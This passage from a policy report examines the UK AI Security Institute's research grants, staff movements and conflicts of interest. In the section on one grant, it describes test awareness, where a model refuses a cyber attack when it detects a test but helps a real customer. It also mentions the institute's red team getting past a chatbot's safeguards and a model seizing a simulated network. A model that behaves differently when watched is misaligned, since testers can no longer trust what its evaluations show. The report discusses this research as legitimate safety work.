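| Projects funded | 20 | no figure | 60 |

### The systemic safety grants

In the AI Safety Institute's progress report of May 2024, Hogarth argued that many of the risks from AI would come from the setting in which people used a model rather than from the model itself. He wanted the institute to study how resilient society was as well as what models could do. That week, at the AI summit in Seoul, Michelle Donelan announced up to £8.5 million for such research, according to the government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. The institute called this systemic AI safety. A researcher in this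 area might study how a hospital would notice that a medical chatbot was giving bad advice, without changing the chatbot.

*Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024) invited researchers from any field if they were based in Britain and had a host organisation to receive the money. The host could be a university, a business, a civil society organisation or part of government. The institute hoped to build a community of researchers on the subject, so it wanted people who did not yet think of themselves as working on AI safety. Applications opened in October, and the government planned to make the first awards in February 2025, according to *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*.

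Two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran most of the selection. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose the final 20, according to UK AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. Each project received up to £200,000 for 12 months of work.

Twenty grants of that size cost at most £4 million, less than half of what Donelan had announced. The rest was presumably for a second phase, which UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) mentions. That phase does not appear to have opened.

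The institute's grants reached people outside the usual safety organisations. At Oxford, the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang received one to study how AI should handle hard choices, where neither option is clearly better. A team at Ulster University is examining AI agents in judicial decisions, and the Health and Safety Executive's research centre is working on AI in high-hazard industries. Some of the other projects, such as one on the privacy risks of smart wearables and another on synthetic data for developing self-driving cars, are at the edge of what most people in the field would call AI safety research. These may be good projects, but not everyone working on them should be counted as a new AI safety researcher.

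### The Challenge Fund

The institute opened the £5 million Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025. The fund was for research closer to the institute's own, such as preventing misuse of AI and protecting models' safeguards from attack. Universities and non-profits in any country could apply for grants of £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could support between 25 and 100 projects.

UK AISI's *Grants* asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is the right test for a programme meant to enlarge the field, but it is hard to enforce because applicants who would do the work anyway have no reason to say so. The institute assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor from its own staff, who helped improve the proposal. It normally paid successful applicants monthly in arrears, which universities can manage more easily than small charities.

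The fund closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025). The institute does not appear to have published a list of winners, so outsiders cannot easily tell who received the £5 million or whether the institute spent all of it.

### The Alignment Project

The largest programme opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from a group of governments, companies and charities led by the institute. The founding partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The programme also offered up to £5 million worth of computing, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025).

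Any university, start-up, non-profit or independent team in the world could apply for a grant, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. Start-ups could also receive venture capital in return for shares. The government's grants listing, *The Alignment Project*, invited researchers who had never considered working on alignment to apply.

In six weeks the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By the time it announced the awards in February 2026, new partners had raised the total funding to £27 million. The funded projects were in eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the projects received the whole £27 million, the average award was £450,000, but the total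 may include computing as well as cash.

Several winners came from fields with little connection to AI safety. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They are applying the same methods to AI systems, for example to study what a system should be made to forget. Yonatan Kahn, a physicist at the University of Toronto, will generate artificial particle physics data to study how models learn. Because he knows exactly what is in the data, he can check whether a model has found the real pattern.

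Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, is working on failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a tester who runs 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. At a company with 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times a day. Jiang wants to estimate such rates with statistical tools that other fields already use for rare events. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes her project, Kahn's and two others in Canada.

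### What one grant pays for

DSIT is giving two years of funding to a project led by Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping at the ELLIS Institute, an AI research centre in Tübingen, Germany (ELLIS Institute, 2026).

They are studying test awareness, a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. A model might refuse to help with a cyber attack whenever it recognises a test, but agree when a customer makes the same request. This is a serious problem for the institute's own testers, because the model would do well in the test and they would learn very little about how it behaves in use.

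The team plans to publish benchmarks for measuring test awareness, methods for detecting signs of it inside a model, and recipes for "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it. It also plans to release code for steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. If researchers can use steering to make a model less aware of a test, they can check whether it then behaves worse.

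The grant pays five full-time researchers for a total of ten years' work. ELLIS did not publish the amount, but the largest awards in that round were £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The grant therefore provides at most £100,000 a year per researcher, including any overheads and computing it covers. An engineer at the bottom of the institute's Level 5 costs £123,299 a year in pay and pension contributions alone.

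All three leaders already ran groups that worked on AI safety, although two had started theirs only in the autumn of 2025. The five researchers may include newcomers, but the grant mainly enlarged an existing safety team and did not bring in senior researchers from other fields.

Other grant holders can spend the money in much the same way. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) allowed salaries, computing, travel and a share of office costs. A grant could support a PhD student while she worked on the project, but not for a full four-year doctorate. It could not pay for training, because the institute expected teams to have the necessary skills already. This restriction fits poorly with inviting people who had never considered alignment. A statistician, for example, can bring her own methods but has to learn the field in time the grant doesn't pay for.

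### Where the money went

The table sorts projects by the location of the first organisation named. The institute did not list the size of each systemic grant, so the money column shows the maximum each place could have received.

| Lead organisation | Systemic grants | Maximum value | Alignment Project awards (ten of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 6 | £1.2 million | 0 |
| Oxford | 3 | £0.6 million | 0 |
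| Cambridge | 1 | £0.2 million | 0 |
| Rest of the UK | 10 | £2 million | 0 |
| Abroad | 0 | – | 10 |

Organisations in London, Oxford and Cambridge led half of the 20 systemic projects. The other half were based as far away as Belfast, Edinburgh and Leeds, so these grants were spread more widely than the institute's own jobs. Universities led 17 of the projects, and the Alan Turing Institute, the health technology company Newton's Tree and the Health and Safety Executive led one each. Two of the university projects also had partners abroad.

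The ten Alignment Project awards are those that the institute described in its announcement or that the recipients' organisations publicised. Five are in Canada, four in the United States and one in Germany. Universities lead eight, and the other two went to the ELLIS Institute and LawZero, a Canadian non-profit. Stanford has three of the American awards, two of which appear in Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The ten are not a representative sample, because the institute chose its examples to show variety and some universities publicise their awards more than others. The other 50 probably include British projects. Only the four Canadian university awards have a published amount, $165,000 each for the first year.

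The grants do little to bring people to London, because holders stay with their existing employers. The Alignment Project's terms discourage moving, because the funding agreement ends if a lead researcher changes university during the project. For example, a professor who left Toronto for University College London would lose her grant.

London might still gain the people grant holders hire. If a year of one researcher's time costs £100,000, the six London systemic grants would employ 12 people for a year. Some of them may have come from elsewhere, but few researchers will emigrate for a 12-month job, and some of the money probably paid for existing staff.

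### What grants can and cannot replace

Bergemann and Morris hold named chairs at two leading universities and are very unlikely to give them up for a two-year civil service contract at £145,000, but they can spend part of their time on alignment and bring colleagues with them. A grant also avoids most of the obstacles the institute faces as an employer, because the holder needs no visa or civil service grade and the institute doesn't have to pay a pension. Grants are probably the cheapest way for the British government to get senior people to work on basic research.

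Grants are much less useful for testing models. The institute cannot expect outside researchers to stop their other work when an unreleased model arrives, and it cannot easily share secret information with them. A minister who wants advice the same afternoon also needs someone on the staff. So the grants add to the institute's research without reducing the number of testers it has to recruit.

Academics often complain that grants are too short, and applicants did so here. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. It also wanted work to begin about two weeks after the funding agreement was signed. One applicant pointed out that this left no time to recruit anyone. The institute replied that applicants could include recruitment in their timetables and that it might accept a start as late as March 2026. It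 was willing to fund work for well over six months, as it did with the two-year grant in Tübingen, but a year is still very short for a newcomer who has to learn the subject first.

Another worry is that academics will study whatever the institute finds interesting. UK AISI chose priority areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated, and its sponsors helped shortlisted applicants rewrite their proposals. But it was open to other topics, and the sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the final versions. The institute's preferences matter because the field has few other funders. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder and also Transformer's main funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The Alignment Project's first £15 million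 was worth roughly $20 million. A second large funder with different priorities probably gives researchers more freedom than they had before, even if it has firm views of its own.

The companies' money is more troublesome because OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, while the institute was testing OpenAI's models. Anthropic and Microsoft also support the project. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence which projects won, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* on the news aggregator Particle.news. This is believable for the first round because applications had closed five months before the government announced OpenAI's support. The money most likely paid for more of the projects that reviewers already liked.

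Even so, the project's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, and any limits on publication could depend on the funder. The institute could reduce the concern by publishing which funder paid for which project. There is also a potential conflict of interest, because Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board and founded LawZero, which won a grant. UK AISI had told applicants that it would consider conflicts from the first stage, but it did not explain in its announcement how it had handled this one.

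The number of staff also limits how many grants the institute can manage well. Sponsors had about four weeks to help 101 shortlisted applicants, and they typically hold monthly calls with the projects that won funding. If each sponsor looks after five projects, the 60 funded projects need 12 sponsors, who presumably also have their own research to do. The institute was already short of senior people. Professors can supervise their own students, which helps, but an economist who is new to alignment may need more advice from a sponsor than an experienced safety researcher would.

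Quinn, writing for the technology news site DIGIT, questioned whether funding on this scale could keep up with the industry's growth. The £27 million (about $36 million) is roughly a third of what Hogarth said companies were spending on a single training run in 2023. Bergemann and Morris don't need to train a frontier model to work out a theory of incentives, but the gap matters more for experimental projects, whose results on small models may not hold for large ones.

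### Results so far

Research funded by the Alignment Project has started to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, published in September 2026, acknowledges grants from the project and from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It concerns midtraining, a stage between a model's first training on huge amounts of text and its final adjustments. Developers can use this stage to try to teach the model good behaviour. Because the work had two funders, it is hard to say how much of it would have happened without the British money.

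The systemic projects were under way by June 2025, so most should have finished by the summer of 2026. The institute does not appear to have published an evaluation of them. It requires a final report from every Alignment Project grant holder, but the longest grants will run into 2028. A useful evaluation would measure how many grant holders had worked on AI safety before and how many were still doing so a year after their grants ended.

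Whether they continue will depend partly on further funding, which has become less certain. In February 2026 the government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer, and in March UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still told researchers to expect it. By August the institute thought it was "unlikely" to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. A physicist who took up alignment in early 2026 on a one-year grant may therefore have to look for new funding before she has published much, and she could probably still get it in physics.

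## Where researchers came from and where they went

People who win the institute's grants can keep their jobs, but most who join its staff have to leave one. Some staff have since left the institute, so its effect on London depends on where they went next as well as where they came from. The institute does not appear to have published figures for either. The careers of a few people, mostly senior, can be traced from public information.

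### Six careers

| Person | Came from | Work at the institute | Latest known position | Type of hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xander Davies | Harvard | leads the red team | same post, May 2026 | additional |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | chief technology officer | vice-chair, and part-time fellow at Stanford | probably additional |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | research director, then chief scientist | runs a nonprofit in Berkeley | move within the region |
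| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Cambridge | adviser who helped to found it | Cambridge and Oxford | move within the region |
| Yarin Gal | Oxford | research director | not known | shared appointment |
| Chris Summerfield | Oxford | research director | same post, June 2026 | probably shared appointment |

"Region" in the last column means London, Oxford and Cambridge. Each verdict depends on a guess about what the person would have done without the institute.

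Davies, an American, is the clearest addition to London because his alternative was a technology job in San Francisco. The New York Times report in The Indian Express did not give his reasons for joining, but it described work that few 25-year-olds could find elsewhere. His team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team tells companies about such weaknesses so they can fix them. Davies would not count as an addition if Google DeepMind would otherwise have hired him in London, but nothing in the report suggests he considered working there.

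Whether the institute brought Leung to London depends on where she was working for OpenAI. OpenAI had not yet opened its London office when the government set up the Taskforce, so if she was in California, the institute brought her over. But she may have transferred to the London office later. In September 2026 she gave up two full-time jobs, as the institute's chief technology officer and as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office announced that she would become vice-chair and also a part-time fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University in California. It did not say where she would live, so she may leave London, though she will still spend some of her time working for Whitehall.

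The government recruited Rajkumar from his doctorate at Cambridge, so his appointment did not bring a new researcher to the region. Earlier he had been a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco and a researcher at Mila, an AI institute in Montréal, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. He left the government in August 2024. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* quoted his announcement, in which he called the work "an honour and a privilege" but gave no reason for leaving. He returned to his paused doctorate, became a visiting fellow at Oxford and helped to lead the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He therefore stayed in the region, and the EU benefited from his experience of building a government team.

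Gal remained an Oxford professor while he worked for the Taskforce, and Summerfield seems to have done the same at the institute. A shared appointment gives the government part of an expert's week without adding a person to the region, but it can still add safety research. Summerfield's subject was cognitive neuroscience, so if he would otherwise have kept studying the human mind, the time he spends on AI's effects on society adds to the field. Gal's appointment is less likely to have added research time because he already ran a machine learning group.

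### Why Irving came and why he left

Irving has explained both of his decisions in public essays. Besides wanting to help companies coordinate, he thought senior technical people willing to work on policy were even scarcer than those on the labs' safety teams, so he could make more difference in government. He asked many people for advice, and all but one favoured the institute. More personally, he found it hard to live day to day with the fact that safety research inside a company can speed up AI development, though he thought the research was often still worth doing. He called it a relief to do work he was confident was good overall.

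In May 2026 he published a second essay, *Reflections on AISI*, to announce that he was leaving what he called his favourite job so far. He had left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at the institute in April 2024. Within days he was checking the technical wording of the safety commitments for the Seoul summit. At first he spent about 80% of his time as a technical adviser on safety cases. By the end he spent about 20% of his time on alignment and the rest across most of the institute's research teams.

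He had also changed his mind about research outside the AI companies. When he left DeepMind, he expected to set technical safety research aside and advise on policy. He thought most of the research he cared about needed the companies' models and computing power. By 2026 he considered this "a bad take". Some experiments need full access to the most advanced models, but he thought people inside the companies easily came to see those experiments as the only important ones, partly through groupthink. Independent researchers could try methods the companies were neglecting.

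This argument should help the institute recruit company researchers who fear that joining the government means giving up serious research. But it applies equally to a nonprofit. Irving wrote that the institute's work is sometimes good because the institute is part of the government, and sometimes because it is an independent organisation full of talented people. A researcher persuaded only by the second point has little reason to stay in the civil service.

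Irving was leaving to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, and he planned to start an alignment nonprofit. He did not complain about pay or the institute's remit, and he thought the friction of working in government had decreased in many ways. He might have kept any complaints to himself, since he was staying on as an adviser and used the essay to ask readers to apply for his job. But family reasons do explain a move to California. In 2024 the institute announced a San Francisco office, which was supposed to have its own research director. If it had opened as planned, Irving might have been able to move without leaving the institute.

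His move in 2024 counts as one within the region if he would otherwise have stayed at DeepMind until his family moved, since the institute then only took him from one London employer to another. But his unease about company work suggests that he might have left anyway. If he would have gone back to California two years earlier, he was an additional hire for the two years that the institute kept him in London.

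### The nonprofit he founded

Several of Irving's colleagues joined his nonprofit, Resolution. Its launch announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, named Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, from the institute's alignment team, among the founders and said more of the team were joining. The other founders came from Timaeus, an alignment research group. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It wants to find principled reasons to trust AI systems in situations where nobody can easily test them, for example by proving that a training method leads to safe behaviour under stated assumptions.

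The founders, who had been researchers at the institute, considered joining an AI company, which would have given them better access to models. They decided against it partly because, if alignment turns out to be very difficult, they want to be free to say so loudly. They also thought safety research at the companies had narrowed to too few approaches.

Resolution has money to hire because the charitable funder Coefficient Giving approved a $160 million grant to it, which *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* described as the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. At the exchange rate the New York Times used in May, the grant is worth about £120 million, nearly twice the institute's annual funding, though Resolution is the smaller organisation. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of it depends on a combination of successful hiring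 and computing needs, so Resolution has a financial reason to recruit quickly. It promises to pay well above what universities and nonprofits normally offer, although it will not match the shares that AI companies give their staff. If Resolution's senior salaries are higher than £145,000, the institute will struggle to compete for the same people.

Resolution's founders admitted that experienced researchers are scarce and that their recruitment may make the shortage worse. They do not currently plan to hire early-career people who need a lot of mentoring. The institute does hire such people, but it has lost some of the researchers who could have mentored them.

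The alignment team also ran the Alignment Project. By August, a second round of the project had become unlikely. The departures may be part of the reason, though the institute did not cite them. In October, the institute was still recruiting for its alignment red team.

London may lose fewer researchers than Whitehall, because some who leave the institute for Resolution may stay in the city. Resolution's main office will be in Berkeley, but some researchers will work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. The founders did not say how many would stay in London.

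Herbie Bradley, a Cambridge doctoral student who helped set up the institute, is founding an AI start-up in San Francisco, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), an American think tank. Neither Irving nor Bradley chose London as a base, though two organisations are too few to show a pattern.

### A wider sample

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) is a better starting point for a count because it lists 66 contributors, many of them not well known. It gives only their names, but someone could look up each person's previous job and check every year where they were working. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

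Only four of the six people in the first table are on the list: Davies, Irving, Leung and Summerfield. At least three of the 66 (about 5%) had left their full-time jobs by late 2026. They were Irving, Leung and Tom Reed, who had worked mostly on testing models before release. Others may have left without any announcement. The list is also biased towards people who test models. It omits Pfau and Holness-Tofts, and so misses the departures from the alignment team. Gal is also absent, possibly because he had left or because he did not work on the report.

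Another sample consists of 14 researchers and technical leaders whose moves are public. The previous employer is known for 11 of them, the next employer for nine, and both for six.

| Type of employer | Before joining | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 6 | 3 |
| Nonprofits | 3 | 5 |
| Frontier AI companies | 2 | 0 |
| Start-ups | 0 | 1 |
| Government | 0 | 0 |

Leung counts as having left for a university, although she is still the institute's vice-chair. Rumman Chowdhury, who went back to Humane Intelligence, counts as having left for a nonprofit.

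Six of the 11 came from London, Oxford or Cambridge, and five of those six came from universities. The group probably overrepresents academics, because Hogarth announced most of the 11 in the first year, when he needed well-known people quickly, and it includes almost none of the engineers who joined later. The AI Security Institute says its technical staff have experience from leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs, and The New York Times also mentioned recruits from British intelligence agencies, but neither gave numbers.

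None of the nine leavers went to a company that builds frontier models, but this is weak evidence that few leavers do. If a quarter of all leavers joined such companies, a random sample of nine would still include none of them about 7.5% of the time. Irving, Pfau and Holness-Tofts went to Resolution together, and counting their move as one decision raises the chance to about 13%. The sample also isn't random. People who start organisations want publicity, so they are easier to find than an engineer who joins Google DeepMind and may only update her LinkedIn profile.

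The managers whose next jobs are known, Ollie Ilott, Adam Beaumont and Brigit Goebelbecker, did not go to AI companies either.

### Does the institute enlarge the pool?

The institute's supporters can point to people it brought to London, such as Davies. It also gives people training for the field somewhere to work. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, took 74 people on its three-month fellowships in 2025 and ran groups in both London and Washington for the first time. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the institute among the places where people from its programmes went next, but does not give the number who went to each. Without the institute, some of them might have moved to Washington or left the field. Irving told readers early in their careers that few places were better for combining a public mission with advanced technical work and good mentors,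 although he was trying to recruit them.

The less favourable view is that the institute takes scarce senior people from other employers. CEPA wrote, with approval, that the institute had "poached top talent" from Google DeepMind and other leading labs, but named nobody. In the sample, only Irving and Leung fit this description. Universities seem to have lost less. Krueger returned to academia after six months, and Gal kept his university post, though a professor with a second job presumably has less time for students.

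No employer in London appears to have complained publicly about losing candidates to the institute. Some may well have lost them without saying so, since employers rarely advertise that someone preferred a rival, and a small nonprofit may want the institute's grants or cooperation. For GovAI, sending people to the institute is a success it can report to donors. People also leave the institute for nonprofits. Reed went to GovAI and then became a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, where he interviewed Irving about his new organisation.

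The institute may also be training people for the AI companies. Some staff told the New York Times that they were doing a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. A tester who knows how the government looks for dangerous abilities would be useful to any company preparing to release a model. If she joined DeepMind's safety team, she would still work in London and DeepMind's models might become safer, but the government would have to find and train a replacement.

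AI safety researchers have a growing choice of employers in London. In spring 2026 AI News reported that Anthropic had around 200 employees in Britain and that DSIT staff had drawn up proposals for the company to expand its London office. DSIT was therefore trying to attract a company that competes with it for researchers. But a larger Anthropic office could also help the institute, because an American may be more willing to emigrate for a two-year contract if other employers in London might hire her when it ends.

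The institute probably brings more junior researchers to London than senior ones. Young researchers have fewer ties to their home cities, and the institute can train them, whereas most of the senior researchers it announced by name already worked in the region. The effects of hiring each group are hard to separate because some junior researchers come to work with the senior ones. Hiring Irving, who already worked in London, may have brought others from further away.

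### How long people stay

The institute does not appear to have published staff turnover figures. Average length of service would be misleading because the institute has grown so quickly. The Cooperative AI Foundation, the charity that hired Goebelbecker, wrote that the institute grew from "dozens to hundreds of staff" during her two years there. Even if nobody had left, nearly 70 of the 100 technical staff in August 2025 would have been there for less than 15 months.

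Of the researchers known to have left the institute, Chowdhury left within months, Irving after about two years, and Leung after nearly three years of full-time work. Looking only at those who left makes retention seem worse than it is. Hogarth announced the appointments of Summerfield and Irving in the same report in February 2024, and Summerfield was still there in June 2026.

A fairer method would be to follow everyone who joined in the same period and count how many were still there after two years. The 15 people on the Civil Service Commission's 2025 list are a convenient group to follow because they were all on two-year contracts. By the end of 2027 it should be clear who stayed and where the rest went, although the list covers only part of the staff.

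### Shares, later jobs and conflicts of interest

People who move between the companies and the institute can have conflicts of interest both when they arrive and when they leave. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the Taskforce. According to the New York Times, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. Without dilution by new investors, a stake worth $100,000 at the lower valuation would be worth $22.5 million at the higher one. The newspaper did not report the size of Hogarth's stake, but he called his decision "expensive".

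Researchers from AI companies may have the same problem, because the companies often pay them partly in shares. Someone who has to sell those shares gives up any future gains as well as her old salary, and a comparison of salaries doesn't count those gains. The institute does not seem to have published what it requires of ordinary researchers who own shares in a company it tests.

The conflict of interest when staff leave is harder to see. A tester who hopes to work for a company might hesitate to press it about a weakness she has found, or she might press harder, since the company's safety team presumably wants people who find serious faults. The business appointment rules are meant to deal with this, but a six-month wait without pay would be hard on someone whose contract had lasted only two years. There are no public figures on how many of the institute's leavers have asked for permission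 or what conditions they received.

The known cases involve more prominent people. Rishi Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. Under separate rules for former ministers, he had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which replied in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025).

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative before the Bletchley summit, joined Anthropic in September 2026 to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk science. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reported that a government department had reviewed the overlap between the two roles and approved safeguards. Five days after joining Anthropic, Clifford announced that he was leaving ARIA. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford presented his departure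 as his own decision. MPs have asked to see the department's assessments.

Clifford got into difficulty by trying to hold two posts at once, and he was criticised in Parliament despite having official clearance. He did not test models for the institute, but a researcher who joined a company whose models she had tested could face similar questions, even if she had followed every rule.

Rules for individuals do not address the institute's own dependence on the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that it was in "daily conversation" with the industry, including Anthropic. The companies can refuse the institute access, some help fund its grants, and any of them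 could be a tester's next employer. The institute still publishes some findings unfavourable to them. But it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, and outsiders cannot check whether it is equally frank in private.

Irving has a milder conflict of interest. He planned to stay on as an adviser to the institute while starting his nonprofit, Resolution, and in his leaving essay he offered to talk to people who might want his old job. Both organisations need experienced alignment researchers who will accept less than the AI companies pay, so a candidate who asks him for advice may wonder which one he would prefer her to join.

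## What the rest of government gained in technical knowledge

Technical literacy here means that officials outside the institute can ask for the right evidence about an AI system, understand it and act on it. Employing experts does not by itself achieve this, because ministers can ignore or misread a sound test result. It is also a stricter standard than using AI at work, since someone can use a chatbot all day without being able to judge a claim that it is dangerous.

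In one of the institute's results from April 2026, a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, took over the whole of a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. A technically literate official responsible for water supplies would ask whether anyone had been defending the network and how much computing power the model had used. She would notice that ten attempts is a small sample, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. She would then have to decide whether to warn the water companies.

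### How knowledge leaves the institute

The simplest way for technical knowledge to reach the rest of government is through meetings. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving described collaborating with experts in machine learning, law, policy and the civil service to work out how the government should deal with AI. He said the institute had plenty of access to very senior decision makers and that its research had informed important policy choices, mostly out of public view. He was recruiting at the time, and outsiders cannot check the private examples.

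The institute also publishes evidence. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 gave decision makers data but deliberately made no policy recommendations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. One finding was that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Officials still have to work out what that means for a hospital or a tax office, so the report is most useful to departments that already have some expertise.

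The intelligence agencies probably learn the most. Some of the institute's staff came from them, and it shares unpublished research with certain agencies, as The Indian Express reported. Adam Beaumont came from GCHQ to run the institute and then went back, presumably knowing much more about how to test frontier models. The institute's partners also include the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the UK government named in February 2025. The agencies know about real attackers and the institute knows about models, so they can learn from each other, though most of what they exchange is secret.

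Technical knowledge can also spread through promotion. Ollie Ilott spent two years running a team that looked for AI's dangers, then left the institute in August 2025 to become DSIT's interim director general for AI. In that role he took charge of both the institute and "AI opportunities", which includes efforts to get more people using AI, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*.

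There is much less sign of the institute lending its researchers to other departments. The clearest public example of a secondment in this area brought an outside adviser into government and did not involve the institute's staff. Laura Gilbert, who works at the Ellison Institute of Technology in Oxford, spent one day a week advising DSIT on AI, according to OpenUK. She had previously founded the data science team at 10 Downing Street in 2020 and the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence in 2023. The Downing Street team helped the 2023 Taskforce with computing in its early days. Some of Whitehall's technical knowledge therefore predates the institute.

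### The Prime Minister's adviser on AI

In August 2025 Keir Starmer appointed Jade Leung as his adviser on AI while she remained the institute's chief technology officer. This gave the institute a direct link to the Prime Minister for about a year. Leung divided her time between the institute and No 10, and reported to both Starmer and the Technology Secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

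Because Leung was both one of the institute's leaders and Starmer's adviser, she could tell him directly if it found something alarming in a model, without the result passing through several layers of officials who might soften or misunderstand it. She could also tell her colleagues at the institute what he needed to know. The drawback was that she could not give him independent advice on whether the institute's tests were any good or whether it deserved more money.

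Her job at No 10 was also much wider than safety, so she can't have spent all her time explaining test results. When she stepped back at the end of September 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with securing an AI deal with Ukraine and setting up AI Growth Zones, which are areas for building data centres.

Leung's predecessors came from the same small group. Henry de Zoete, who was Rishi Sunak's adviser until July 2024, had led the work to set up the institute and now helps to run it. Matt Clifford, whom Leung replaced, had prepared the Bletchley summit. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that Clifford had left at the end of July for personal reasons. All three successive advisers were well informed, but they are weak evidence that technical knowledge had spread to the rest of government, because each had helped to build or launch the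 institute.

The Cabinet Office said in September 2026 that the Prime Minister would get a new adviser "in due course". As of early December, the government does not appear to have named one. Leung still advises part-time as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the new AI Taskforce.

### The other taskforce

The AI Taskforce that Andy Burnham created in July 2026 is easy to confuse with the 2023 Taskforce, because ministers modelled both on the Vaccine Taskforce and Ilott has been the senior official in each.

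| | 2023 Taskforce | AI Taskforce of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister | Rishi Sunak | Andy Burnham |
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | Lord Vallance |
| Senior official | Ollie Ilott | Ollie Ilott |
| Main work | research on frontier AI risks | AI strategy, growth and public services |
| Relation to the institute | became the institute | separate body in the same office |

The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gave the AI Taskforce the job of directing the government's AI strategy and getting the public sector to adopt AI. The taskforce belongs to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new office that combines No 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office and is also taking over responsibility for the institute. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported Ilott's appointment that August. The taskforce as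 a whole reports to Narayan and the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, but Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, reports directly to Burnham.

This could spread the institute's knowledge widely across government. A department that wants an AI agent to process benefit claims will deal with the AI Taskforce, whose top official knows what such agents have done in tests. But the taskforce's success will depend mainly on whether it delivers growth and better services, and its staff may not welcome evidence that slows a project down. The taskforce is too new for anyone to tell whether the knowledge will spread.

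### The wording of the Seoul commitments

In his first days at the institute, Irving checked the safety commitments for an AI summit that Britain was about to co-host in Seoul.

Small differences in wording can matter a great deal in such a text. Suppose a draft asked companies to test a model "before release". A company could keep that promise while its own staff used an untested model for months. Someone who has worked in an AI lab would probably spot this faster than a diplomat would. (The example is invented; Irving has not said which words he changed.)

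At the summit in May, 16 companies committed to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. In a separate agreement, 28 international partners accepted that frontier models should not have certain abilities without suitable safeguards. Ilott and Leung wrote that the negotiated text named chemical and biological weapons and models that evade human oversight.

Officials did at least one thing differently when choosing the wording of the commitments, which was to have Irving, a former DeepMind researcher, check it. Whether this improved the commitments is unknown. Only Irving has publicly described his part in them, and the drafts do not appear to be public. De Zoete, one of Britain's two lead negotiators at Seoul according to the Oxford Martin School, could presumably say more, but he is now a director of the institute.

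The episode meets part of the definition of technical literacy, because somebody in the negotiating team knew that the text needed expert checking and whom to ask. This is useful, and would have been difficult in June 2023, when DSIT had one specialist. But a negotiator who gets an expert to correct a paragraph has not acquired the expert's knowledge, and may need help again next time.

### From the Mythos tests to a letter

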